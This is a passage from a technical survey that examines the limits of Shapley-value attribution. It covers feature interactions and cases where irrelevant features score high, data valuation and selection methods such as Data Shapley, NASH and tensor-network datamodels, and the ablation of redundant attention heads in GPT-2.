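When features are independent, joint effects inside the model are the only problem. In the model $f = X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, with independent features that average zero, each feature gets a score of 1 at the input (1, 1, 1), because $X_2$ and $X_3$ split their joint effect of 2 equally.

However, a small change in $X_2$ or $X_3$ moves the output twice as much as the same change in $X_1$. Replacing $X_2$ with its average lowers the prediction by 2, while replacing $X_1$ lowers it by 1. Sivill and Flach accept that the equal scores make sense as shares of the change from the average prediction, but object that the scores don't reflect how the model behaves.

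When a prediction is the product of $d$ independent features that each average zero, all the features get the same score, $f(x)/d$, however much their values differ. For example, features with values 1, 2 and 50 give a prediction of 100, and each scores 33.3. But raising the first feature by 1 increases the prediction to 200, raising the second by 1 increases it to 150, and raising the third by 1 increases it only to 102.

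The equal scores make sense for proportional changes, since a 1 percent increase in any of the three features raises the prediction by 1 percent. But they mislead somebody who wants to know how much the prediction changes when a feature increases by one unit.

Kumar and colleagues compare Shapley values with a crude rule that gives zero to features with no effect and an equal share to all the others. For a linear model, this rule would be nearly useless, because a feature with a coefficient of 100 would score the same as one with a coefficient of 1. They argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative about how changing a feature affects the output of a non-additive model. This is fair for pure products, where the two rules give the same scores, but too strong for models that mix separate and joint effects, because Shapley values still reflect the separate effects.

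### How often interactions matter

Gosiewska and Biecek also tried to measure how common the problem is. Their method, iBreakDown, calculates the effect of fixing each feature alone and the interaction between each pair. It reports a pair as a unit when the interaction is larger than either feature's separate effect. For the boy on the Titanic, it assigned 53.5 points to age and class together, leaving only about 2 for sex.

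They trained four models on each of 28 classification datasets and explained 50 predictions from each model, or 5,600 in total. Three of the models were boosted trees. Trees of depth 1 use a single feature each, so a sum of them is additive, while deeper trees can combine two or three features. The paper's tables give these results:

| Model | Explanations with an interaction, out of 1,400 | Share |
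|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 205 | 15% |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 466 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 650 | 46% |
| Random forest | 715 | 51% |

The total is 2,036, or 36 percent of the explanations, although the paper's text gives about 71 percent. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute the 205 detections in additive models to correlations in the data. The detections could also come from converting a sum of tree outputs into a probability, because the probability flattens out near 0 and 1, which can create interactions that the sum didn't have.

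Even so, the method found a strong pairwise interaction in about half of the random forest's explanations. The rate varied greatly between datasets, from all 50 explanations for two of them to none for two others. The benchmark measures how often additive explanations leave out a strong interaction, but not how often this leads people to wrong conclusions.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

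A stronger criticism is that Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. To prove this, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a definition of relevance that doesn't depend on Shapley values. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if keeping their values fixed guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

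One of their examples has three yes/no features. If $X_1$ is 1, the model outputs the value of $X_2$, and if $X_1$ is 0, it outputs the value of $X_3$. All inputs are equally likely, so the average output is 1/2.

For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ form the only minimal set that guarantees this output, so $X_3$ is irrelevant. Yet the Shapley values of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8. $X_3$ gets a nonzero value because fixing it at 1 before the other features raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4.

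For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing $X_1$ and $X_2$ is enough to guarantee that output, and so is fixing $X_2$ and $X_3$, so all three features are relevant. But $X_1$ gets a score of zero, because fixing it adds 1/4 when only $X_2$ is already fixed, subtracts 1/4 when only $X_3$ is, and makes no difference in the other orders.

Huang and Marques-Silva then checked all 65,536 functions of four yes/no features. In 62 percent of them, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs, and across all functions this happened for only about 10 percent of inputs. In 12 percent of the functions, a relevant feature scored zero for some input. In decision trees trained on six public datasets, irrelevant features outscored relevant ones for between 3 and 59 percent of inputs, depending on the tree.

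In the same experiments, the SHAP software ranked the features in the same order as the exact Shapley values for only 113 of 3,200 inputs to these trees. Some errors that users blame on Shapley values may therefore come from approximating them.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that misleading Shapley values are not limited to small functions, since examples exist for any number of features from four upwards. An irrelevant feature can have the largest score of all. In the paper's example, the output is 1 if $X_4$ is 1 and exactly one of the other three features is 0. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 0, and $X_4$ is irrelevant because the first three features guarantee this output whatever its value. The first three features each score −0.12, while $X_4$ scores +0.17.

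This proof doesn't show that such cases are common. For reversed rankings among four features, its lower bound guarantees only one function, although the exhaustive search found 40,448. The comparison also uses absolute scores. $X_4$ has the largest absolute score, but that score is positive and the output is 0. Somebody who asked what pushed the output down would look at the negative scores and find the three relevant features, while ranking by absolute score, as many charts do, would put the irrelevant $X_4$ first.

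### Choosing another value function or another question

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that these failures come from how people set up the game. Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive attribution depends on assumptions, and that it is usually pointless to ask which of two explanations is correct before deciding what properties an explanation should have. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose a ten-item checklist of assumptions for researchers to report.

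Switching between the interventional and conditional value functions doesn't answer the main objections. The examples with $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$ and with products, like those of Huang and Marques-Silva, use independent features, so both value functions give the same scores.

Setting $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction, and to 0 otherwise, is a more radical change that does help with relevance. An irrelevant feature then never adds anything, so the null player axiom gives it a score of zero. A relevant feature turns at least one insufficient set into a sufficient one and never does the reverse, so its score is positive. For the input (1, 0, 1) in the three-feature example, the scores become 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

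This repair supports the reply, but it has two limitations. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for an important class of logical circuits, so unless P = NP, there is no fast way to calculate scores that always get relevance right for that class. The new scores also still divide joint effects. For the input (1, 1, 1), the game becomes the glove game, and the scores are 2/3 for $X_2$ and 1/6 each for $X_1$ and $X_3$. You can't tell from these scores that $X_1$ and $X_3$ can replace each other.

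The other defence is that people use Shapley values to answer the wrong question. SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average prediction. Kumar and colleagues note that this comparison can be odd, because there may be no case whose prediction equals the average. A model that outputs only 0 or 1, for example, never predicts an average of 1/2. The question is still legitimate, and the scores are a legitimate way to divide the difference. But this defence doesn't make the scores useful to somebody who needs to know what will happen if a feature changes.

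For example, the models $X_1 + X_2 + X_3$ and $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$ have identical scores at (1, 1, 1), but raising $X_2$ from 1 to 2 increases the output by 1 in the first model and by 2 in the second. Any method that uses only the scores to predict whether the increase exceeds 1.5 must be wrong about one of the models, and if both are equally likely, it can do no better than chance. One more call to the model, with $X_2$ set to 2, would settle the question.

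### Additive models as a test of SHAP

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues have published impossibility theorems for feature attribution. *InstaSHAP* (2025) groups these with Huang and Marques-Silva's results as proofs that Shapley values must fail in particular applications. It traces all these failures to SHAP having the same limits as a generalized additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature.

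The paper's central theorem is that SHAP scores can settle every hypothesis about a model that could be any member of a class if and only if no model in the class has interactions. A similar result holds for Faith-Shap of order $k$, which succeeds only if no interaction involves more than $k$ features. Both theorems use the conditional value function, so redundancy between correlated features also counts as an interaction.

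This suggests a practical test, which is to train an additive model on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy or predictions, users can generally trust SHAP on that dataset. If it falls well short, SHAP may be hiding interactions. *InstaSHAP* reports three such comparisons:

| Task | Original model | Additive model | With some interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle rentals (error) | 6.6% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
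| Tree species from terrain (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species from photographs (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

For bicycle rentals, the missing part includes a synergy between the hour and whether it is a working day, because people travel at different times at weekends. For tree species, altitude and soil type are partly redundant, since some soils occur only at certain heights. In both cases, a model with a few low-order interactions does as well as the original neural network and is still readable. The bird classifier is harder to simplify. Letting neighbouring patches of the photograph interact closes less than half the gap, so the network probably depends on interactions between more patches or more distant ones.

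The test can mislead in both directions. A poor result may only mean that the additive model was trained badly, as *InstaSHAP* acknowledges. A good result doesn't guarantee simple scores when features are correlated. The model $X_1 + X_3$ is additive, yet the conditional approach still splits credit between $X_3$ and its duplicate. Two equally accurate models can also reach their predictions differently, so it is safer to compare the predictions themselves.

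The same connection makes scores faster to calculate. InstaSHAP trains an additive model on inputs with random features masked, and weights the masks as Kernel SHAP does. Each feature's function then gives its Shapley value without a new calculation for each case. In synthetic tests, these estimates were more accurate than those of FastSHAP, which trains a neural network to output the scores. But the speed depends on restricting each feature's score to depend only on that feature's own value, whereas the boy's score for second class depends on his age.

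### Dropping negative interactions

Most of these critics object that scores hide interactions. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, make a different complaint, that negative interactions push the scores of important features too low. They rewrite the Shapley value as what a feature produces alone plus a weighted sum of its interactions with every other feature:

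$$\phi_i = v(\{i\}) + \sum_{t=0}^{n-2} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{t}} \sum_{j \neq i}\ \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\} \\ |T| = t}} \Delta_{ij}v(T)$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}v(T)$ is the discrete derivative of the pair when the features in $T$ are present. If all these interactions are zero or positive, the game is convex, meaning that a contributor never adds less to a coalition after others join it. It is then natural for all contributors to cooperate, and it makes sense to divide the total among them. Neural networks usually don't produce convex games, because their features often duplicate one another and their outputs level off once there is enough evidence.

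Chang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two groups of four features. The output is the sum of the highest value present in each group. The first group has the values 1, 1, 1 and 4, and the second has 6, 6, 6 and 7. The feature worth 4 gets a Shapley value of 3.25, but the feature worth 7 gets only 2.5, because it shares most of its credit with the three features worth 6.

Chang and colleagues propose replacing every negative interaction in the formula with zero. Their new rule, Aggregated Positive Interactions, gives the two features scores of 4 and 7. They drop the efficiency axiom, which they blame for the low scores because a fixed total means some features must lose when others gain.

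Whether the Shapley values rank these two features correctly depends on the purpose. The feature worth 4 on its own gets 3.25, and the feature worth 7 gets 2.5. That order is correct for removal, since removing the first lowers the output by 3 and removing the second lowers it by 1. The new rule ranks them correctly by what each can do alone. Every interaction in this example is zero or negative, so the new scores equal the features' separate values. They sum to 32, although the output is 11.

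The rule prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling to zero. In an XOR game, where the outcome occurs when exactly one of two features is present, each feature scores 1 instead of 0. But the rule doesn't change the scores when interactions are positive. In $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$ at (1, 1, 1), all three features still score 1.

The rule also loses linearity. In an OR game each feature scores 1, but if we explain the negative of the same output, each scores −1/2, not −1. This could matter for a two-class classifier, where evidence for one class is evidence against the other. Chang and colleagues themselves warn against discarding negative interactions when a fall in the output is meaningful, as in regression.

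The rule was tested on two image classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet50, and on BERT, a language model trained to judge film reviews. To save time, the interactions were approximated from the models' gradients. In a negative review containing the words "can hardly be taken seriously on any level", the estimated Shapley values highlighted only "hardly be", while the new rule highlighted the whole phrase. In photographs, the new rule mainly highlighted parts such as an animal's eyes or a car's wheels. Its explanations were on average 30 percent less complex than those of other methods, where a less complex explanation concentrates credit on fewer features.

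This evidence is modest because most of the comparisons are individual examples, and an explanation that looks sensible to a person may not match what the model uses. Chang and colleagues also measured the model's output after inserting the highest-scoring image patches or deleting the lowest-scoring ones. The new rule did well on these tests, but Kernel SHAP sometimes did better, and the researchers suggest that their approximation may be the reason.

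### How people use the scores

A misleading score does harm only if someone acts on it. Kumar and colleagues review several early studies of how people use such explanations. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists who used interpretability tools, including SHAP. Many misunderstood what the scores represented but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

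Samir Passi and Steven Jackson (2018) observed a similar pattern in a company's data science team. Managers declared a model useful after seeing that its most important features matched their business intuitions. When some features looked wrong, a data scientist told them that models don't treat data as people do. People who reason this way take a plausible list of features as evidence for the model but don't take an implausible one as evidence against it.

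Better explanations don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In a 2018 study by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people shown a transparent model with few features became better at anticipating its predictions but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. Hilde Weerts and colleagues (2019) tested SHAP and found no evidence that its explanations helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

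Given these results, users are unlikely to correct for interactions on their own. The results don't show how much of the misplaced trust comes from interactions, since people can also trust the scores of a perfectly additive model too much. Shapley residuals, scores for groups of features, and the interactions that SPEX finds in text all provide information that individual scores lack, but they also give people more to interpret.

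Kumar and colleagues recommend starting from a specific question. A data scientist may want to know whether a model relies on an accidental pattern in its training data, or whether it would be more accurate without a certain feature. They can use SHAP scores to decide where to look, but not to answer either question. The direct test for the second question is to retrain the model without the feature and measure its accuracy.

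## Training data: valuation, selection and removal

When the contributors are training examples, the value $v(S)$ is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in $S$, usually measured as accuracy on a validation set of examples not used in training. A developer can use the resulting scores to pay the people who supplied the data, to choose a smaller training set, or to look for the documents behind a bad answer. Payment is a problem of fair division, but the other two uses depend on the combined effect of a group of examples.

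### How the scores become additive

Ghorbani and Zou call the Shapley value of this game Data Shapley. Their algorithm adds training examples in random orders and retrains the model after each one. When another example would hardly change the accuracy, the algorithm stops and assigns the remaining examples in that order zero contribution. Even with this shortcut, it needs so many training runs that people have mostly used it on small models.

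Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, need only one trained model. They estimate an example's leave-one-out score in two steps. The first step estimates how the model's parameters would shift without the example, and the second estimates how that shift would change the loss, a measure of error, on a test case. For a group $S$ out of $n$ training examples, the predicted change in test loss after removal is

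$$\hat{I}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s training loss, the direction of parameter change that raises that loss fastest, and $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the test loss. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse converts gradients into parameter shifts. Both steps are linear approximations, so the effects of several examples add up. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of retraining.

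Linear datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, are additive by design. The analyst trains models on many random subsets of the data and fits a linear regression that predicts each outcome from the examples present. Each example's coefficient is its score. If every example is present half the time, these coefficients estimate Banzhaf values.

Data Shapley scores make predictions about groups of examples only when someone adds the scores up. Keeping the examples with the highest scores implicitly adds them up, because this choice maximizes the total score. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, prove that summing any fixed list of scores gives each example the same effect in every group, however sophisticated the method behind the scores. An analyst can avoid this problem by recomputing the scores after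 each change to the data.

In an early test, summed influence scores predicted group effects better than one might expect. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, compared the predicted and actual effects of removing large groups of examples from several real datasets. The two correlated well for many kinds of groups, although the predictions were often far off in size. Such scores can therefore show which of two data sources matters more, even if they can't show how much removing either one would raise the loss. Koh and colleagues also showed mathematically that the correlation arises only under certain conditions, so it needn't hold for other data.

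Additivity is also a good approximation for a single step of training. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) treats each parameter update as a game among the examples in that batch, and adds up each example's Shapley values over the whole run. With a linear approximation, an example's score for one update depends only on how well its gradient lines up with that of the validation data. On GPT-2, a small language model, this approximation was off by less than 10 percent per update, and adding pairwise interactions reduced the error to less than 4 percent. The method, In-Run Data Shapley, gave negative scores to about 16 percent of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Removing that text made training faster and the model better. However, the scores all come from a run on the full dataset, so they don't show how leaving out an early example would have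 changed later steps.

### Copies and complements

Suppose a validation set has six photographs of dogs, two of cats and two of birds. The training set has two copies of the same dog photograph, one photograph of a cat and one of a bird. A model trained on a subset $S$ of the training photographs recognizes a kind of animal if $S$ includes at least one photograph of that kind, and $v(S)$ is the number of validation photographs the model gets right.

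The two dog pictures share the credit for six photographs, so each has a Shapley value of 3. The cat and the bird each score 2. If there is room for only two training pictures, the scores favour the two copies:

| Pair chosen | Sum of Shapley values | Photographs recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Both dog copies | 6 | 6 |
| One dog and the cat or bird | 5 | 8 |
| Cat and bird | 4 | 4 |

A model trained on a random pair recognizes 7 photographs on average, so choosing the pictures with the highest scores is worse than chance here. A linear datamodel fitted to every subset has the same four coefficients and leads to the same mistake. Choosing by leave-one-out scores is worse still, because both dog pictures score zero and the cat and the bird rank highest.

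Heo and colleagues correct influence functions for overlap between examples by letting the test loss curve. Let $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$ be the parameter shift for example $i$, and let $H_f$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss. The predicted change in test loss from adding a group $S$ is then

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}\nabla f^{\top} u_i + \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} u_i^{\top} H_f u_j$$

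The first term is the usual sum. The second includes a term for every pair of examples, which is positive when the two push the model in similar directions. Suppose that for one example, the first term lowers the loss by 0.10 and the second adds back 0.02, for a net reduction of 0.08. With two copies, the first term doubles to 0.20 but the second quadruples to 0.08, so the net reduction is 0.12 and the second copy contributes 0.04, half as much as the first.

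For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues show that the pair term is the product of the two examples' prediction errors and a measure of their similarity. Two similar examples with the same label are redundant, because their errors have the same sign. If their labels differ, their errors have opposite signs and the examples complement each other, because together they mark the boundary between the classes. ProxySPEX found the same pattern among the CIFAR-10 photographs.

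Across six combinations of dataset and model, the corrected scores tracked the results of retraining without a group substantially better than the plain sums did. Heo and colleagues then used the correction to choose examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, picking them one at a time and lowering the scores of candidates similar to those already chosen. This method beat earlier ones on five of seven tasks. In the same setting, selection by ordinary influence scores did worse than random selection. The correction is still partial because it assumes that the parameter shifts are additive.

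### The dispute over data selection

In some published experiments, training on the examples with the highest Data Shapley scores clearly beat random selection, while in others it had no advantage. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) investigated why the results differ in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*.

Suppose someone has to decide which of two training sets is better and knows only the Shapley values. Their decision rule can be measured by how often it is right when the first set is at least as good and how often it is right when the second is better, taking the worst possible value function in each case. These two rates can't sum to more than 1, which a coin toss already achieves. The proof relies on the many ways value functions can differ without changing the Shapley values. For any list of Shapley values and any two training sets, one value function with those Shapley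 values favours the first set and another favours the second.

In one example, three clients hold data, and the validation set draws equally on sources A, B and C. In the first case, each client has data from a different source. In the second, clients 1 and 2 both have the data from A and B, and client 3 has the data from C. Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. In the first case, clients 1 and 2 together perform as well as clients 1 and 3, but in the second, clients 1 and 2 reach an accuracy of 2/3 while clients 1 and 3 reach 1.

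This is a worst-case result about all possible games, and Wang and colleagues also prove that the scores work in some realistic ones. Suppose a dataset mixes clean and bad examples, and replacing a bad example with a clean one never hurts, whatever else is in the training set. If the developer wants to keep as many examples as there are clean ones, choosing those with the highest Data Shapley scores is optimal. Mislabelled data often meets this condition, since a wrong label is harmful in almost any training set. The harmful text in the Pile may be similar.

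The scores are also optimal if each example has a fixed weight and the outcome never falls as the total weight rises. Such a game can be far from additive. For example, the outcome might stay at 0 until the total passes a threshold and then jump to 1. The scores are still optimal because one total ranks all the training sets. No fixed weights can rank the sets of animal photographs this way, because a dog picture is worth more than a cat picture when paired with the bird but less when paired with another dog. Wang and colleagues suggest fitting a function of this kind to the observed outcomes before relying on the scores. In their experiments, Data Shapley selected data better when the function fitted more closely.

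Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, give a different condition. They treat selection as a series of choices in which the value of the next example depends on those already chosen. Ranking by Data Shapley replaces the real value function with a linear one, and so ignores this dependence. They measure how much it matters by the curvature $c$ of the value function:

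$$c = 1 - \min_i \frac{v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})}{v(\{i\})}$$

The fraction compares what an example adds when it joins the training set last with what it adds when it joins first. The measure applies to games with diminishing returns, where extra data never hurts and an example never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. If $c = 0$, the game is additive. Tian and colleagues summarize the result as a guarantee that the highest-scoring examples achieve at least $(1-c)^2$ of the best possible performance for a training set of that size. That is 81 percent when $c = 0.1$ and 25 percent when $c = 0.5$.

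The guarantee is fragile because the example with the steepest decline sets the curvature for the whole dataset. One pair of exact copies, neither of which adds anything to the other, raises $c$ to 1 and reduces the guarantee to zero, even if the other examples don't interact at all. The condition also excludes examples that are useful only together. It is therefore more useful for certifying that additive scores are safe than for showing that they will fail.

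A greedy search, which adds whichever example helps most given those already chosen, would pick a dog and then a cat or a bird. But greedily choosing 100 examples out of 1,000 takes about 95,000 training runs. Chi and colleagues instead search on an approximation of the value function that is faster to compute and keeps the function's diminishing returns. They report substantial improvements over existing data values.

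### NASH: combining scores test case by test case

Tian and colleagues kept the Shapley values but combined them differently. Because accuracy averages over many test cases, two training examples with the same overall score can help with different cases. In one dataset, two examples each had an overall score of 0.0036, but their scores on individual test cases had a correlation of only 0.18.

Their method, NASH, calculates a separate Shapley value for each training example on each test case. This needs no extra training, because measuring a model's accuracy already involves checking its prediction for every case. Adding the separate scores together would only return the ordinary Data Shapley scores, by the linearity axiom. NASH instead chooses the training set $M$ that maximizes

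$$\sum_{t} -\exp\Bigl(-\lambda \sum_{i \in M}\phi_i^{(t)}\Bigr)$$

where $\phi_i^{(t)}$ is example $i$'s Shapley value for test case $t$ and $\lambda$ is a setting. The exponential flattens out, so further credit on a test case counts for less once the chosen examples already cover it. A greedy search then picks examples one at a time.

For the animal photographs with $\lambda = 2$, NASH first picks a dog. Adding the second dog would then raise the objective by 1.40, while adding either the cat or the bird would raise it by 1.73, so NASH picks one of those two. With $\lambda = 1$, the curve is too straight and NASH still picks both dogs. Tian and colleagues report that their results did not depend much on $\lambda$.

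The argument for NASH assumes that a training example that sometimes helps with a test case never hurts it, and vice versa. For every training example in a wind dataset, fewer than 0.2 percent of the sampled marginal contributions broke this rule, partly because most contributions to a single prediction are zero. Tian and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a high enough total score on a test case usually means a correct prediction. In an illustrative calculation for choosing 400 examples out of 2,000, the chance of error is about 0.4 percent.

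Tian and colleagues compared NASH with random selection and Data Shapley on three small classification datasets with 200 training examples each. They also fine-tuned BERT and Llama-2-7B on film reviews, paraphrases and questions of whether one sentence implies another, with up to 8,530 examples to choose from. For these language tasks, they also tested influence functions and two other scoring methods. NASH did best in all six main tests at every training set size. Data Shapley was sometimes no better than random, though it did well on two of the language tasks, which they attribute to uneven data quality.

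When up to 30 percent of the training labels were flipped, Data Shapley improved relative to random selection, as Wang and colleagues' theorem would predict, but NASH still beat Data Shapley. NASH also beat selection by Banzhaf values. Once the Shapley values were available, NASH took less than a minute to choose 10,000 examples out of 20,000.

These results make a good case for combining scores non-linearly. But apart from random selection, every method compared with NASH in the main tests selected the data with the highest individual scores, so the tests don't show whether NASH beats other methods that allow for overlap. The experiments also measured success by validation accuracy, which NASH uses to choose the data, so the gains on new cases could be smaller.

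Splitting accuracy into test cases doesn't help when the interaction lies inside one test case. Heidari and colleagues describe a question that a model answers correctly only if its training data includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so every pair totals 1/2. NASH would therefore have no basis for choosing between pairs, even though only four of the six lead to a correct answer.

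The same problem affects how researchers evaluate attribution methods. A common benchmark, the linear datamodelling score, measures how well sums of individual scores rank the results of retraining. In this example, even exact Shapley values can't rank the pairs. In an experiment with eight groups of training data, one non-linear model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the real outcomes. When Heidari and colleagues replaced those predictions with sums of the model's Shapley values, the correlation fell to 0.39.

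### Tensor-network datamodels

An alternative is to predict the outcome of each training set directly, without reducing it to individual scores first. A datamodel that lists every interaction soon becomes too large, so Heidari and colleagues write the outcome as a sum of $R$ products:

$$\hat{v}(S) = \sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{j=1}^{n}(\alpha_{rj} + \beta_{rj} z_j)$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if group $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, and the model learns the numbers $\alpha_{rj}$ and $\beta_{rj}$. If an outcome requires ten particular groups to be present, one product, $z_1 z_2 \cdots z_{10}$, can represent it. If any one of the ten is enough, the model needs two products, because the outcome is $1 - (1-z_1)(1-z_2)\cdots(1-z_{10})$. This second case has 1,023 nonzero Harsanyi dividends. The method can therefore represent interactions among many groups with few numbers, if the interactions have this kind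 of structure. A second version, called a tensor train, multiplies a chain of small matrices, one for each group.

Heidari and colleagues tested both versions on a reasoning task with 24 groups of training data. A small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, had to apply three additions in a row, such as +4, +7 and +3. Two of the additions could be learned only from the 24 groups, and each was taught by three interchangeable groups. The researchers trained a new transformer on each of 1,024 random subsets of the groups, about 0.006 percent of the possible subsets, and tested the predictions on 256 others. In the middle columns of the table, an error of 1 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the mean. The last column gives the error, in units of log probability, when all three groups that teach one addition are removed together.

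| Datamodel | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets | Joint-removal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Linear plus pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

With 1,024 subsets, the tensor train's prediction error was 89 percent lower than the linear model's. Doubling the number of subsets barely helped the linear model, because it was limited by its form rather than by a lack of data. We can check this with a simplified version in which the outcome is 1 if at least one group teaches each addition and 0 otherwise. In this version, the best additive rule explains 40 percent of the variance, compared with the 33 percent that the linear model explained in the experiment.

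The task was built to contain strong interactions of the kind these models represent well. The tensor train also had an advantage, because the order of its matrices matters and one of the two candidate orders put groups that teach the same addition side by side. An investigator looking for unknown interactions wouldn't know which groups those were. The sum of products doesn't depend on the order, and it did nearly as well.

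The gap was much smaller in a more ordinary setting. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open language model, on documents that linked sports with kinds of music. Five such links gave ten groups of documents, and they trained on 88 different combinations of these groups. On combinations held out from fitting, the average R² was 0.579 for the linear datamodel and 0.668 for the sum of products. Adding only pair interactions to the linear model lowered its average to 0.565, while averaging several sums of products raised theirs to 0.734. The linear model thus captured most of what a single non-linear model could, and the difference is uncertain with so few training runs.

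Better predictions did not always lead to better choices of data either. On the 24-group task, the researchers used each datamodel to choose the best three groups for each of ten problems. After training on 1,024 subsets, the linear model and the tensor train each found a complete set for eight problems, while the sum of products found one for all ten. Kernel SHAP's additive fit estimated Shapley values for groups of news articles with a median error of 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the tensor train.

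### Tracing a behaviour to its documents

Suppose a model repeats a false claim that it could have learned from any one of five documents. As in any OR game, all the leave-one-out scores are zero, so someone who tests the documents one by one would conclude that none of them was responsible. Each document has a Shapley value of 1/5, but with 50 such documents it would be 1/50 and easy to overlook.

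In a version of the reasoning task with 12 groups, two groups taught each of the three necessary additions. Removing any single group left the pool of training examples unchanged, so every exact leave-one-out score was zero. When Heidari and colleagues used these scores to choose four groups, the chosen groups covered all three additions only 10 percent of the time. Groups chosen with the linear datamodel covered all three 65 percent of the time, and those chosen with several non-linear datamodels did so 100 percent of the time.

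Investigators should therefore remove suspicious documents as a group. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, tests such group removal. It corrupts facts in the training data, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada, so that the model learns to say an Italian cheese came from Canada. For each corrupted fact, it removes the ten training examples that a method ranks highest and retrains the model. Averaged over five runs, the retrained model gave the false answers less often when attribution methods chose the examples than when simpler baselines did.

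Similar examples tend to get similar additive scores, so the top of the list often contains many near-copies. The top-ranked examples therefore make a poor training set, but the ranking helps an investigator find and remove every source of a false claim.

Documents that are not near-copies may also be sources. Using In-Run Data Shapley, Wang and colleagues found that a training text contributed significantly to a model's performance on a complete rewrite that kept only its topic. A search for matching wording could therefore miss documents that are enough to sustain the behaviour. Ten documents may be able to cause the behaviour even if it survives their removal, because an eleventh could have the same effect. An investigator can test this by training a model on the ten documents and unrelated background data, leaving out all other likely sources. If the behaviour appears, the ten were enough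 to produce it.

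## Components inside a neural network: backups and counterweights

Several components of a model can do the same job, just as several documents can teach it the same behaviour. These components include attention heads and the neurons in the layers between them.

### Scoring components and finding circuits

Researchers usually score a component by ablation, which means replacing its output and measuring how much the model's output changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output or its output on an unrelated text. This gives a leave-one-out score but requires a separate run of the model for each component. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates every score from one forward and one backward pass. It multiplies the gradient, which is the model output's sensitivity to a component's output, by the change ablation would make to that component's output. The estimate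 is accurate only if the model's output changes linearly with the component's output.

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Researchers look for one by collecting the components with high scores, then checking that the behaviour remains when they switch off the rest of the network.

Another way to score a component of a language model is by its direct contribution to the model's prediction. Each component adds its output to a running total, and the model converts the final total into a number, called a logit, for every possible next word. A word's logit is therefore very nearly the sum of the components' direct contributions. But this sum describes only a single run. Later components read the running total, so removing one component changes their outputs.

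Self-repair occurs when other components change in ways that make up for the missing one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as the direct contribution lost minus the fall in the correct word's logit. If a head contributes 0.5 to that logit and removing the head lowers it by only 0.2, the other components have repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually partial, varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

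### Completing a sentence with the right name

The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. In a typical prompt, Mary and John visit a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit for this task. Three heads, the primary name movers, copy Mary's name to the output. Eight others, the backup name movers, do more of this copying when the first three are removed.

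The usual measure of success is the margin, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured an average margin of 2.57 and removed the heads in different combinations:

| Heads removed | Sum of the individual losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
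| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. For random sets of eleven heads, the joint damage is about equal to the sum.

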